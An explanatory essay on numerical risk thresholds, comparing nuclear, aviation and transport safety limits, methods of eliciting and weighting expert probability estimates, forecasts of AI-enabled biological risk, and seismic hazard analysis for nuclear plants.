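Koessler and colleagues report that British nuclear regulation applies HSE's two boundaries for members of the public, one in 10,000 and one in a million, per plant-year.

The American objective for prompt deaths, one in 2 million, is 200 times stricter than the British upper boundary. But a British plant may not operate above its boundary, whereas the American figure is a goal for the regulations as a whole, so American reactors don't have to be 200 times safer. A regulator that sets a target therefore also needs to specify what happens to someone who misses it.

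Individual risk also doesn't account for the size of an accident. A thousand accidents that kill one person each and one accident that kills a thousand can give every individual the same chance of death, but many regulators treat the single large accident as worse. They set limits for such accidents on a frequency-fatality curve, which plots how often accidents kill *N* or more people against *N*.

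For the transport of dangerous substances in Britain, the upper limit at *N* = 1,000 is one in 10,000 per year and the lower limit is one in a million per year. If an analyst estimates that accidents of this size will occur once in 50,000 years, the risk is between the two limits, so it is neither unacceptable nor low enough to accept without further thought.

The slope of the line depends on how much extra weight large disasters are given. If accidents with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer, the expected number of deaths stays the same along the line. The NRC's advisory committee wanted somewhat more caution and proposed raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so that an accident killing 1,000 people would count as much as about 4,000 deaths occurring one at a time.

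Limits for the same number of deaths vary widely between countries and industries. For fixed installations and tunnels, Switzerland considers an accident that kills 1,000 people unacceptable at a frequency above one in a billion per year and acceptable below one in 100 billion. Both limits are 100,000 times stricter than the British ones for transport. An AI developer borrowing a limit from another industry could therefore cite official precedent for very different levels of risk.

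### The aviation limit and its exception for software

In American aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Certification authorities derived this figure from accident records. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them. That suggested a limit of one per 10 million flight hours for all systems together. The authorities then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of one per billion.

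The limit for each condition depends as much on the number of conditions as on the accident record. With 1,000 conditions, the same overall limit would allow each only one failure in 10 billion hours. Koessler and colleagues describe a simpler case from American rocket launches, which once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. The regulator later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million, close to their sum. A company that set separate targets for biological, chemical and cyber misuse would likewise have to add them up to find the total risk it was accepting.

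Engineers can estimate how often a pump or a sensor will fail from its service history, but new software has no such history, and nobody can test it long enough to make up for that. Aviation authorities therefore don't assign a failure probability to software. Instead, they accept DO-178C, an industry standard that ties the required work to the harm an error could cause. Its levels run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives for development and verification, compared with 26 at Level D, where failures have only minor effects. At Level A, for example, developers must show through testing that each condition in a program's decision can change that decision's outcome on its own.

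An auditor can check whether a company did the work required for Level A, but no formula converts that work into a rate of one failure per billion hours. An aircraft can therefore meet its numerical target even though nobody has quantified how much its software contributes to the risk. Decades of flying provide some reassurance that the method works for conventional avionics. AI developers could likewise require stricter safeguards for more severe kinds of misuse without claiming to know how often the safeguards will fail, but they don't have a comparable record to show that the required safeguards are enough.

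### The case for and against numerical limits in AI

Koessler and colleagues see consistency as one of the main advantages of a risk threshold. Separate capability thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons might allow very different levels of risk without anyone noticing. Expressing both risks in a common unit, such as expected deaths per year, would reveal the difference and help a company spend its safety budget where it does the most good. They concede that a company could get this benefit by estimating risks without setting a limit. The comparison also requires estimates of similar quality. If the figure for cyberattacks comes from incident records and the one for biological attacks from experts' guesses, the risks may differ even when the figures match.

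Another advantage is that a company can't adjust a limit fixed in advance to suit its risk estimate. But a fixed limit also gives managers more reason to want a low estimate, and Koessler and colleagues warn that companies can exploit the uncertainty in these estimates to get the answer they want "with an added veneer of plausibility".

They suggest involving outside assessors and dividing the estimate among several people, which would make it harder for any one of them to steer the overall estimate. For a biological attack, different assessors might separately estimate the increase in risk at the stages of ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. This helps less if all the assessors err in the same direction. If each of five people understates one step by 20%, the product is 0.8⁵, or about a third, of what it should be.

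A numerical limit also leaves companies free to choose their safeguards, and so to find cheaper or better ones. But regulators have to examine each estimate and may need to produce their own. Neither has all the information needed to do this, since companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might want to misuse them and which targets are vulnerable.

Whoever sets the limit would also have to decide which harms count, and over what period. Koessler and colleagues think that 12 months might suit a company's business cycle, but note that a biological weapon could take several years to develop. A model could then make a major contribution to an attack that happens too late to count. They also suggest counting only fairly direct effects, since a general-purpose technology contributes slightly to a vast number of events.

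Most regulators seem to have copied their numerical targets from other industries or countries. Maritime regulators tried to be more systematic. They used aviation, which has a good safety record, to work out how much economic benefit, measured by company revenue, should justify one expected death. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, because a scientific discovery may be worth far more to society than the developer earns from it.

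Koessler and colleagues conclude that numerical limits should inform decisions about AI without determining them. If an estimate exceeds the limit, for instance, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests. Koessler and colleagues expect the limits to be most useful for setting capability thresholds, and think that companies can rely on the limits more as risk estimates improve.

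### Numbers in AI proposals since 2025

Two years later, Jackson and colleagues still find that AI thresholds are largely qualitative or based on capabilities. Their example, "meaningful uplift" in making a biological weapon, identifies the right concern but is too vague to enforce consistently.

The figures in legislation so far mostly concern severity. According to Jackson and colleagues, California's Senate Bill 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly contribute to an event causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish risk assessments and safeguards for such risks. New York's RAISE Act similarly requires them to disclose how they address severe harms, including AI-assisted weapons development. A risk threshold needs both a severity and a probability, and California's definition gives only the severity, because "plausibly" isn't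 a probability.

HSE's limit for major industrial sites uses almost the same severity but also sets a maximum frequency of one in 5,000 per year. A legislator could adopt that frequency but would first have to decide what it covers. If it applied separately to each of 20 frontier models, all of them could comply and together still cause an average of one such disaster every 250 years. The total permitted risk would also grow as companies released more models, unless the legislator capped it.

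Researchers have made more progress on estimating the risk than on choosing a limit. Jackson and colleagues describe a 2025 proposal by Murray and colleagues that produces a range for the expected yearly damage from AI misuse. Jackson's group also proposes its own method, which calculates the probability that an AI-enabled cyber threat will exceed a level of harm that should trigger a response, such as an audit or a pause in deployment. With either method, someone still has to decide what amount of damage or what probability is too high. Ziosi and colleagues list designing acceptance criteria that are meaningfully tied to harm as one of the field's open problems.

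### Invented precision and hidden numbers

The main objection to a probability target is that it encourages people to invent precision. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, found examples in nuclear power, where analysts have far more data than AI developers do. The Watts Bar and Sequoyah plants in Tennessee have the same basic design and owner. Analysts originally calculated that an accident was about 13 times more likely at Watts Bar than at Sequoyah. After recalculation, it was only twice as likely. A correction that large can change whether a plant meets a target. If a plant's estimated risk is half the permitted level and a recalculation raises it by the same factor of 6.5, the new estimate is more than three times the limit.

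Defenders of numerical targets reply that companies also accept some probability of catastrophe when they use qualitative limits. If a company releases a model because it offers "no meaningful uplift", nobody has to state or defend the probability it has accepted. Two readers of California's law could both endorse its wording without discovering that one considers a disaster plausible at a probability of one in 100 and the other at one in a million. Koessler and colleagues similarly argue that companies already make implicit value judgements whenever they release a model.

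The reply is a good argument for publishing a limit, because people can choose how much risk to tolerate without being able to measure it. But it doesn't show that anyone can tell whether a model meets the limit, which is where the objection is strongest. The NRC takes account of both points by publishing its goals, so that critics can challenge them, and by not treating an estimate just below a goal as proof that a plant is safe.

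Another advantage of the nuclear surrogates is that experience can reveal a large error, though it is much less useful for confirming that a risk is small. A fleet of 100 reactors that exactly met the core damage limit would average one such accident per century. If the true rate were ten times higher, there would be one per decade, and outsiders would soon notice. Confirming with 95% confidence that the fleet met the limit would take about 300 years without an accident.

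A yearly limit on AI catastrophes gives no such early warning, because the first clear evidence of a bad estimate might be the catastrophe itself. Developers would need a surrogate event that happens often enough to count, such as a user getting past the safeguards and obtaining dangerous instructions, and a defensible estimate of how often it leads to mass harm. Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm, which could help with both the count and the estimate.

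## Eliciting probabilities from experts

Analysts who have no failure record for part of a fault tree can ask experts to estimate the missing probability. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) traces the first attempt to standardise this practice to 1975, when the NRC documented how it had questioned its experts and opened the process to scientific review. The experts disagreed widely, and nuclear safety researchers have worked ever since on how to combine such estimates and how to decide which to trust.

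### One elicitation from start to finish

Suppose a developer may release a model only if a panel puts the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack with the model's help below one in 10,000. The organisers first have to choose the panel, whose members should know about pathogens, the people who might want to release them, and what the model can do. Jackson and colleagues report that specialists who understand both a dangerous field and current AI are rare.

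Reputation is a poor guide to who will estimate well. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels, which found that experts' ratings of one another matched years of experience and publication records but not performance. A developer that picks its own panel could also fill it with optimists, and no later step in the procedure would correct for that.

The organisers then have to write a question specific enough to have an answer. Instead of "How dangerous is this model?", they could ask "What is the probability that, within 12 months of release, someone kills more than 1,000 people in a biological attack for which this model provided essential help?" They would still have to define "essential" and specify which safeguards are in place. If one panellist counts only attacks that would have failed without the model and another counts every attack in which it was used, their answers will differ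 even if they agree on all the facts. Testing the questions on a few people beforehand can reveal such problems.

Most specialists have little practice in stating probabilities, so the organisers train them, often with practice questions that show them how narrow their ranges tend to be. Each panellist then gives an estimate privately, with reasons. For a quantity, this is usually a median and a range that has a 90% chance of containing the true value. For a single event, it may be just one probability, although climate scientists running a survey on tipping points also asked for lower and upper bounds.

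Next, the panellists compare their reasons. Discussion can reveal that somebody misread the question or hadn't heard of a relevant experiment, but a senior or talkative member can also sway the others. Delphi, SHELF (the Sheffield Elicitation Framework) and IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") are three widely used protocols that handle this differently.

| Step | Delphi | SHELF | IDEA |
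|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of reasons | In writing over several rounds, usually anonymously | In a workshop with a facilitator | In a facilitated discussion, after everyone has seen the anonymised first estimates |
| Revision | Panellists revise their own estimates each round | The group works towards one shared probability distribution | Panellists revise their own estimates once, in private |
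| Final figure | Consensus, or an average if there is none | What the group agrees a rational, impartial observer would believe | A mathematical average |

A SHELF group can give extra weight to a good argument that only one member thought of, but an outsider can't reconstruct the group's answer from the individual estimates. IDEA calculates the group's answer from those estimates, so an outsider can reproduce it. Nuclear regulators use a more elaborate procedure for earthquake hazards.

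### Cooke's classical model

None of these protocols requires a test of how well the panellists state probabilities. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, proposed such a test with two colleagues in 1988 and developed it into what he calls the classical model. The experts answer the questions of interest and also "seed" questions from their own field. The analyst knows the answers to the seed questions, or soon will, but the experts don't.

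Rothlisberger and colleagues, for example, used the method to estimate how much damage invasive species had done in the Great Lakes since ocean-going ships gained access to them. Nobody can observe what the lakes would have been like without those ships. The researchers asked nine experts 41 questions of interest and 13 seed questions, on topics such as fish catches and angling in 2006, whose answers American agencies later published. Colson and Cooke warn against using general-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, as seed questions. Experts answer these no better than other people, and their scores on them don't predict how well they will do in their own field.

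For each seed question, the expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four bins, and if the expert is well calibrated, the truth falls into them with probabilities of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. Let *p*ₖ be the probability for bin *k*, and *s*ₖ the share of the *N* true answers that actually fell into it. The mismatch between them is

*T* = 2*N* × Σ *s*ₖ ln(*s*ₖ / *p*ₖ).

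The calibration score *C* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. Analysts calculate it from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

With 20 seed questions, the ideal record is 1, 9, 9 and 1. An overconfident expert, whose ranges are too narrow, might have 4, 6, 6 and 4. That gives *T* ≈ 12.4 and *C* ≈ 0.006, so a calibrated expert would do at least this badly about six times in 1,000.

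An expert could achieve good calibration just by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score, which is higher for narrower ones. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's percentiles and the true answer, and extends it by 10% at each end. If *r*ₖ is the share of this interval that bin *k* covers, the expert's information on the question is

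Σ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ / *r*ₖ),

and the information score *I* is the average over all seed questions. On an interval from 0 to 100, percentiles of 5, 50 and 95 score zero, because they say no more than that every value is equally likely. Percentiles of 40, 50 and 60 score about 1.15.

Each expert's weight is proportional to *C* × *I*, except that experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst scores the combined panel as if it were one more expert and chooses the cut-off that gives the panel the best score.

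In practice, calibration affects an expert's weight far more than information does, because information scores within a panel typically vary by a factor of about three, while calibration scores vary by several orders of magnitude. Suppose one expert has a calibration score of 0.5 and an information score of 1, while the overconfident expert above has scores of 0.006 and 3. The products of their scores are 0.5 and 0.018, so the first expert gets about 97% of the weight.

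The nine Great Lakes experts all had strong professional credentials, but their calibration scores ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion. Seven got no weight. The weighted panel's calibration score was 0.93, compared with 0.04 for a panel with equal weights. The two panels' median estimates of the damage were similar, but the equally weighted panel's ranges were 34% wider on average. Poor calibration is common. In 33 studies that used the model between 2006 and March 2015, Colson and Cooke found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate.

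The chi-squared calculation assumes that the seed questions are independent. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) points out that the answers to these questions often share a cause, for instance when they concern the same indicator in several regions. One surprise can then make a good expert miss many questions. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should have rejected 5% of perfectly calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions contained only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

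An expert's errors on seed questions about AI would probably be correlated. For example, next year's results on a dozen benchmarks all depend on how fast models improve, so an expert who misjudges that pace could get most of them wrong.

### The dispute over performance weights

By 2006, analysts had completed 45 studies with the classical model, and in 44 of these, weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that this comparison used the same seed questions, and the same formula (calibration times information), both to set the performance weights and to test them.

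A fairer test leaves some seed questions out when calculating the weights. Robert Clemen removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others, and checked how well the panel predicted the answer to the removed question. Performance weights predicted better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng then found a significant advantage for performance weights in a sample of 28 studies, but no significant advantage in a larger sample of 40.

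Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights, and illustrated this with a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance, the other gives it 20%, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often. Both experts predicted the record equally well, so they get equal weights and the panel's forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail from the record, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the panel's forecast for heads rises to 68%. The panel is then tested on the removed tail, to which it gives only a 32% chance. Removing a head lowers the forecast for heads to 32%, so the panel does worse on every test than if it had kept its forecast at 50%.

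Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, held back larger groups of questions. For each of the 33 later studies, they calculated performance weights from every possible selection of 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights outperformed equal weights in 26 studies, which would happen about once in 1,000 times if the two methods were equally good. Their combined score was typically only 1.44 times that of equal weights, compared with 3.36 times on the questions used to set the weights.

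Performance-weighted panels did better overall than equal-weighted ones because their ranges were about twice as informative. Their calibration on new questions was worse, at about 75% of the equal-weight score, but Colson and Cooke consider this a small loss given that individual experts differ by orders of magnitude. The tradeoff may suit a fishery manager, but a regulator who mainly fears an overconfident low estimate of a catastrophe's probability might prefer the wider ranges that equal weighting produces.

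The evidence is also limited because many of these studies had only ten seed questions, which leaves two for the test, and because Cooke was evaluating his own method. But Eggstaff and colleagues, whose code Cooke and his coauthors adapted, had already found an advantage for performance weights in 45 of 62 studies. However, *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites three papers as evidence that equal weights do about as well or only slightly worse.

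Performance weights seem most useful when the panel includes at least one well-calibrated expert. Their typical advantage on new questions was 54% in studies whose best expert had a calibration score above 0.05, and 14% in the others.

### How the averaging rule can decide a release

Suppose that two experts estimate the yearly chance of a catastrophe. One says one in 1,000 and the other says one in 1,000,000. The arithmetic mean is

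(0.001 + 0.000001) / 2 ≈ 0.0005,

or about 5 in 10,000. The geometric mean is

√(0.001 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.00003,

or about 3 in 100,000. If the limit is one in 10,000, the model fails by a factor of five under the first rule and passes with a factor of three to spare under the second. Nobody has changed their mind about the risk.

The better rule depends on why the experts disagree. If one of them understands the situation correctly and nobody can tell which, the arithmetic mean is the right probability, for the same reason that a small chance of a flawed argument dominates the calculation by Ord and colleagues. If both have made errors that are as likely to multiply the true figure as to divide it, the geometric mean is the more natural choice. Experts often disagree about the basic mechanism of a catastrophe, which favours the arithmetic mean.

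The rules also differ in who can manipulate them. If the optimist says one in a billion instead of one in a million, the arithmetic mean hardly moves, but the geometric mean falls to one in a million. A single panellist can therefore pull the geometric mean below any limit by naming a small enough number. An alarmist can similarly raise the arithmetic mean. If nine panellists say one in a million and the tenth says one in 100, the arithmetic mean is about one in 1,000. The median stays at one in a million, even if the tenth panellist has excellent evidence.

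Weighting the experts by performance doesn't settle whether the risk meets the limit either. The weighted arithmetic mean of the original two estimates meets it only if the pessimist has less than about 10% of the weight, and the classical model often gives an expert less than that.

Colson and Cooke's data provide some evidence against averaging the experts' percentiles instead of their whole distributions. Averaging percentiles produces narrower ranges, and in 18 of the 33 studies the result was so overconfident that a standard test at the 5% level would reject it. But these ranges were for measurable quantities, and they don't show which average works best for probabilities near one in 10,000. A developer can at least choose the rule for combining estimates before anyone answers and publish the individual estimates, so that outsiders can see whether another rule would have changed the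 decision.

### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the most detailed elicitation on catastrophic AI misuse so far. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a strong record in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, then estimated it again assuming that AI models had reached various capabilities by early 2026.

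The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% per year. This rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. In that scenario, it fell to 0.4% if developers kept their models' weights private and protected the models against jailbreaks, and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

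Most participants thought that AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030. But the Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The experts' baseline of 0.3% was therefore an estimate for conditions that no longer held.

The actual risk may have differed from 1.5%. People who learn that AI has matched top virologists by 2026 also learn that AI is advancing faster than they thought, and may raise their estimates partly for that reason. The increase from 0.3% to 1.5% therefore doesn't measure what this ability alone adds. The experts may also have assumed that a model that does well on the test would be equally helpful in a laboratory.

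An experiment soon gave some reason to doubt this. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The control group had only internet access, while the other group could also use several AI models from summer 2025, some without their biosecurity safeguards. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report what 77 forecasters had expected. The figures are the shares of novices who completed all three core tasks.

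| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two actual results was not statistically significant. The virologists, who knew the work best, made the largest errors. The groups were small, so the size of the differences between them is uncertain, but their ranking appears robust.

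Experts had thus been too slow to expect high test scores from AI and too quick to expect practical help from it, so a standard correction for underestimating AI wouldn't fix their forecasts. Superforecasters aren't always more accurate than specialists, either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a 2022 tournament in which participants predicted scores on three AI benchmarks. Specialists gave the scores that models later achieved probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44%, while superforecasters gave them 9%, 7% and 20%. However, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups performed about equally well across all 38 questions with known answers, which covered AI and other subjects.

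Parry and colleagues also asked about a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. The definition covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. At least a quarter of the forecasters therefore put the worldwide risk below one in 10,000, and at least a quarter put it at one in 100 or higher.

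Learning the result of the experiment didn't change the forecasters' views much. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The spread of estimates narrowed considerably, but the forecasters had also seen one another's answers, so some of the narrowing may be due to conformity.

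A developer couldn't compare any of these figures directly with a limit for its own model. In the 2025 study, the median estimate with safeguards was 0.1 percentage points above the baseline. If that difference is the risk AI adds, all models together add one in 1,000 per year, which is ten times a limit of one in 10,000. But if 20 models contributed equally, each would add one in 20,000 per year and meet the limit.

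### What seed questions cannot test

Analysts can score experts on fish catches, benchmarks and laboratory trials, but not on the catastrophe itself. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that analysts rarely observe the variables of interest even in ordinary studies, so they test the method on held-back seed questions. With catastrophes, the seed questions are also much easier than the real one, because they concern values that the expert expects to find inside a 90% range rather than an event far out in the tail.

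More seed questions would hardly help. To confirm that an expert's estimates of one in 10,000 weren't too low, an analyst would need, by the 3/*p* rule, about 30,000 unrelated events with that estimate, none of which happened.

Colson and Cooke consider elicitation ideal for quantities that can be measured in theory but not in practice, such as the toxicity of a new substance in humans. They also cite a warning that predictive expertise may not exist where an outcome depends heavily on people's behaviour. Deliberate misuse of AI is such an outcome. Virologists may know how hard a pathogen is to make, but this gives them no special insight into how many people will try.

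Defenders of the classical model reply that the realistic alternative is untested judgement. A company that rejects elicitation will still rely on somebody's opinion, usually someone with good credentials, and credentials are a poor guide to performance. Seed questions can at least expose bad estimators. If half of the true values fall outside an expert's 90% ranges on familiar subjects, there isn't much reason to trust that expert's estimate of a one in 10,000 probability. This is a good argument for testing experts, but passing the test doesn't show that an expert can estimate such a small probability.

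Choosing the forecasters with the best scores may do little to settle a disagreement, and in the follow-up study it would have left most of the disagreement in place. The 15 forecasters who best predicted the laboratory experiment gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, not very different from the whole group's 0.3%, and the middle half of their estimates still ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%.

Elicitation is easier to defend for intermediate steps in a risk model, such as how many novices could complete a laboratory task, because experiments can later test the answers. Jackson and colleagues think much of the current reliance on experts makes up for evaluations that don't measure what risk models need, and they urge researchers to improve both evaluations and elicitation. Some participants in their workshop wanted to try AI models as simulated experts, since human experts are scarce and expensive,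 but others objected that there was too little evidence to support this. Seed questions could test simulated experts too, if the answers weren't in their training data.

Forecasters can also state in advance how new evidence would change their estimates. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the experiment in which 25% of novices with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it. The median estimate of outbreak risk rose to 0.7%. If a later trial produces that result, an outsider can check whether the forecasters revise their estimates as they said they would, even though nobody can check whether 0.7% is correct.

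## Earthquake criteria for nuclear sites

American nuclear regulators want to know how hard the ground under a reactor might shake once in 10,000 or 100,000 years. Instruments have recorded strong shaking for less than a century, so the estimates rely heavily on expert judgement, as they do for AI-enabled epidemics. But geologists can check some of the judgements about shaking against rocks that have stood for tens of thousands of years without toppling.

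Under older American siting rules, the applicant postulated one large earthquake for each nearby source, placed it where the rules prescribed, and calculated the shaking at the site, without using probabilities. Probabilistic seismic hazard analysis, which dates from the late 1960s, covers every earthquake that could affect the site and estimates how often the shaking will exceed each level. Seismologists call that frequency the "hazard". Wang, who compares the two approaches, stresses that this hazard differs from risk, which also depends on what the shaking would damage.

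### How often the ground will shake

The analysis has three inputs:

- Earthquake sources. In the western United States, analysts can often match earthquakes to known faults. In the east they rarely can, so they draw broad zones instead. NRC's *A Performance-Based Approach to Define the Site-Specific Earthquake Ground Motion* (2007), a guide for licence applicants, calls for a survey of everything within 320 km of the site, with more detailed work at 40, 8 and 1 km.
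- Magnitude rates. Analysts estimate how often each source produces earthquakes of each size, and the largest it can produce. In most regions, earthquakes become roughly ten times rarer with each step up in magnitude, so frequent small ones give some information about rare large ones.
- A ground-motion model. For an earthquake of a given magnitude and distance, the model gives the median shaking at the site and the spread around it. The spread matters because two earthquakes of the same size and distance can shake a site very differently.

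The yearly rate at which shaking exceeds a level *a* is then

*λ*(*a*) = Σᵢ *νᵢ* ∬ P(*A* > *a* | *m*, *r*) *fᵢ*(*m*, *r*) d*m* d*r*,

where *νᵢ* is the number of earthquakes per year from source *i*, *fᵢ* describes how likely each combination of magnitude *m* and distance *r* is, and P(*A* > *a* | *m*, *r*) comes from the ground-motion model.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a fault produces a magnitude 7 earthquake once in 2,000 years, and that each one has a 10% chance of shaking the site at more than 0.30 g (0.30 times the acceleration of gravity). The fault then causes shaking above 0.30 g at a rate of 0.0005 × 0.1, or 5 in 100,000 per year. A surrounding zone produces a magnitude 6 earthquake once in 200 years, each with a 1% chance of exceeding 0.30 g, which adds another 5 in 100,000. The total rate is one in 10,000 per year. Repeating the calculation for other levels of shaking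 gives a hazard curve.

### Logic trees, means and medians

The formula accounts for chance variation, but experts also disagree about its inputs. Analysts represent these disagreements with a logic tree. Each disputed question is a branching point, each answer gets a weight, and each path produces its own hazard curve. In this invented example, experts disagree about whether a fault is still active and about which of two ground-motion models is right.

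| Fault active? | Ground-motion model | Weight of the path | Yearly rate of shaking above 0.30 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (70%) | Weaker shaking (60%) | 42% | 1 in 100,000 |
| No (70%) | Stronger shaking (40%) | 28% | 3 in 100,000 |
| Yes (30%) | Weaker shaking (60%) | 18% | 10 in 100,000 |
| Yes (30%) | Stronger shaking (40%) | 12% | 60 in 100,000 |

The weighted median is 3 in 100,000 and the weighted mean is about 10 in 100,000. With a limit of 5 in 100,000, the site would pass on the median but fail on the mean. The most pessimistic path has only 12% of the weight but contributes 70% of the mean, so changing the assumptions about that one path can change whether the site passes on the mean.

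The NRC's earlier guide relied on median estimates of earthquake hazard. Staff calculated the median probability of exceeding the design earthquake at each of 29 eastern sites with fairly recent designs, and the median of those 29 values became the reference for new plants. This was an "at least as good" rule, since it tied new plants to recent licensing decisions rather than to a stated level of harm. The 2007 guide instead uses the mean, which gives more influence to a minority of experts who expect strong shaking. Applicants must also report the 5th, 16th, 50th, 84th and 95th percentiles, so reviewers can see how much the most pessimistic estimates contribute to the mean.

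### How two studies led to a standard procedure

In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for power companies, each studied earthquake hazard in the central and eastern United States. Livermore's study covered 69 nuclear plant sites. According to the NRC, the experts within each study differed significantly, as did the two studies' mean hazard results. This was a practical problem because people who disagree about a site's hazard will also disagree about how strong a plant there needs to be.

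In the mid-1990s the NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to recommend how probabilistic seismic hazard studies should use experts. The committee concluded that differences between studies commonly came from how the studies were conducted, not from technical disagreements. Its report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), is the basis of what engineers now call the SSHAC process.

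The process has four levels of increasing cost and complexity. At Level 1, a small team reviews the published data and models and builds the logic tree. At Level 2, the team also contacts the specialists behind those models. Level 3 adds formal workshops where specialists present their work and challenge one another's. At Level 4, several experts or teams each build their own model, and a facilitator combines the models.

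The roles are probably the most useful part for other fields. A proponent argues for a particular model. A resource expert supplies data without favoring any model. An evaluator weighs all the models, including their own, and an integrator turns the evaluations into a logic tree. The same person may be a proponent in one session and an evaluator in another, but has to make clear which role applies. A study plan from PG&E, the Californian utility that operates the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, lists all these roles, along with a participatory peer review panel, which attends the workshops and comments while the team can still change the study. Its members may find it harder to reject a study they have helped to shape for years.

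Evaluators aim to capture the "center, body, and range" of informed opinion, meaning the central estimate, the spread of views given most of the weight, and the most extreme defensible views. The committee originally described this as the range of views in the informed technical community. Later NRC guidance refers to technically defensible interpretations, which makes it easier to exclude a view that has followers but little evidence. An AI developer's panel rarely has such a target. Its members usually give their own opinions, so the spread of answers depends on who was invited.

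SSHAC evaluators don't have to pass a test on seed questions, as they would in Cooke's classical model, and they arrive at their weights by argument. The National Academies' *Summary and Conclusions*, part of a review of the committee's work, notes that the work focuses on how to elicit and combine expert opinion and covers much less about how to calculate the hazard from the inputs. An outsider can therefore check whether a team considered a rival model and explained the weight it gave that model, but the weight can still be wrong even if it is well documented.

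Comparing successive hazard studies of the same area provides a partial check on their results. Renault (2017), in *Robustness and Stability of PSHA Results*, reports wide agreement that testing hazard results against data is very difficult, if not impossible, and instead examines how stable the results are when analysts repeat a study. Stable results can still be wrong, because two teams using the same data can make the same mistake. Regulators also revise estimates for existing plants. NRC's *Vogtle Seismic Hazard Report* (2022) gives updated hazard curves for a plant in Georgia, based on a new ground-motion model and better methods of analysing local soil.

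### From a hazard curve to a design

Engineers use the NRC's guide to turn the hazard curve into a level of shaking to design for. The target is a yearly chance of at most one in 100,000 that shaking will cause the "onset of significant inelastic deformation", the point where a structure begins to deform permanently. A structure reaches that point well before it collapses, so the criterion includes a margin against collapse.

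The applicant starts with two points on the mean hazard curve. Suppose that the shaking exceeds 0.30 g once in 10,000 years and 0.75 g once in 100,000 years. The ratio between them is

*R* = 0.75 / 0.30 = 2.5,

and the design factor is

max(1, 0.6 × *R*⁰·⁸) = max(1, 0.6 × 2.08) ≈ 1.25.

The applicant multiplies the one-in-10,000 shaking by this factor and designs for 0.30 g × 1.25, or about 0.37 g. The applicant must repeat the calculation for each frequency of vibration, because a tall structure and a stiff pump respond to different ones.

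The factor accounts for how quickly shaking grows as earthquakes get rarer. If another site had the same 0.30 g at one in 10,000 but 1.20 g at one in 100,000, the ratio would be 4 and the design level would be about 0.55 g. If the ratio is below about 1.9, the factor is 1. If it is above 4.2, the hazard curve no longer fits the formula's assumptions, and the applicant may use 45% of the one-in-100,000 shaking.

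If the hazard curve follows a power law between the two points, as the guide assumes, shaking will exceed 0.37 g about once in 17,500 years. A plant that failed whenever shaking exceeded that level would fail nearly six times as often as the target allows, so the structure has to provide the rest of the protection. NRC staff expect their engineering criteria to keep the chance of unacceptable performance below about 1% at the design level and below about 10% at one and a half times that level. Fitting a standard failure curve through those two limits and combining it with the hazard curve gives a yearly chance of unacceptable performance of about one in 100,000.

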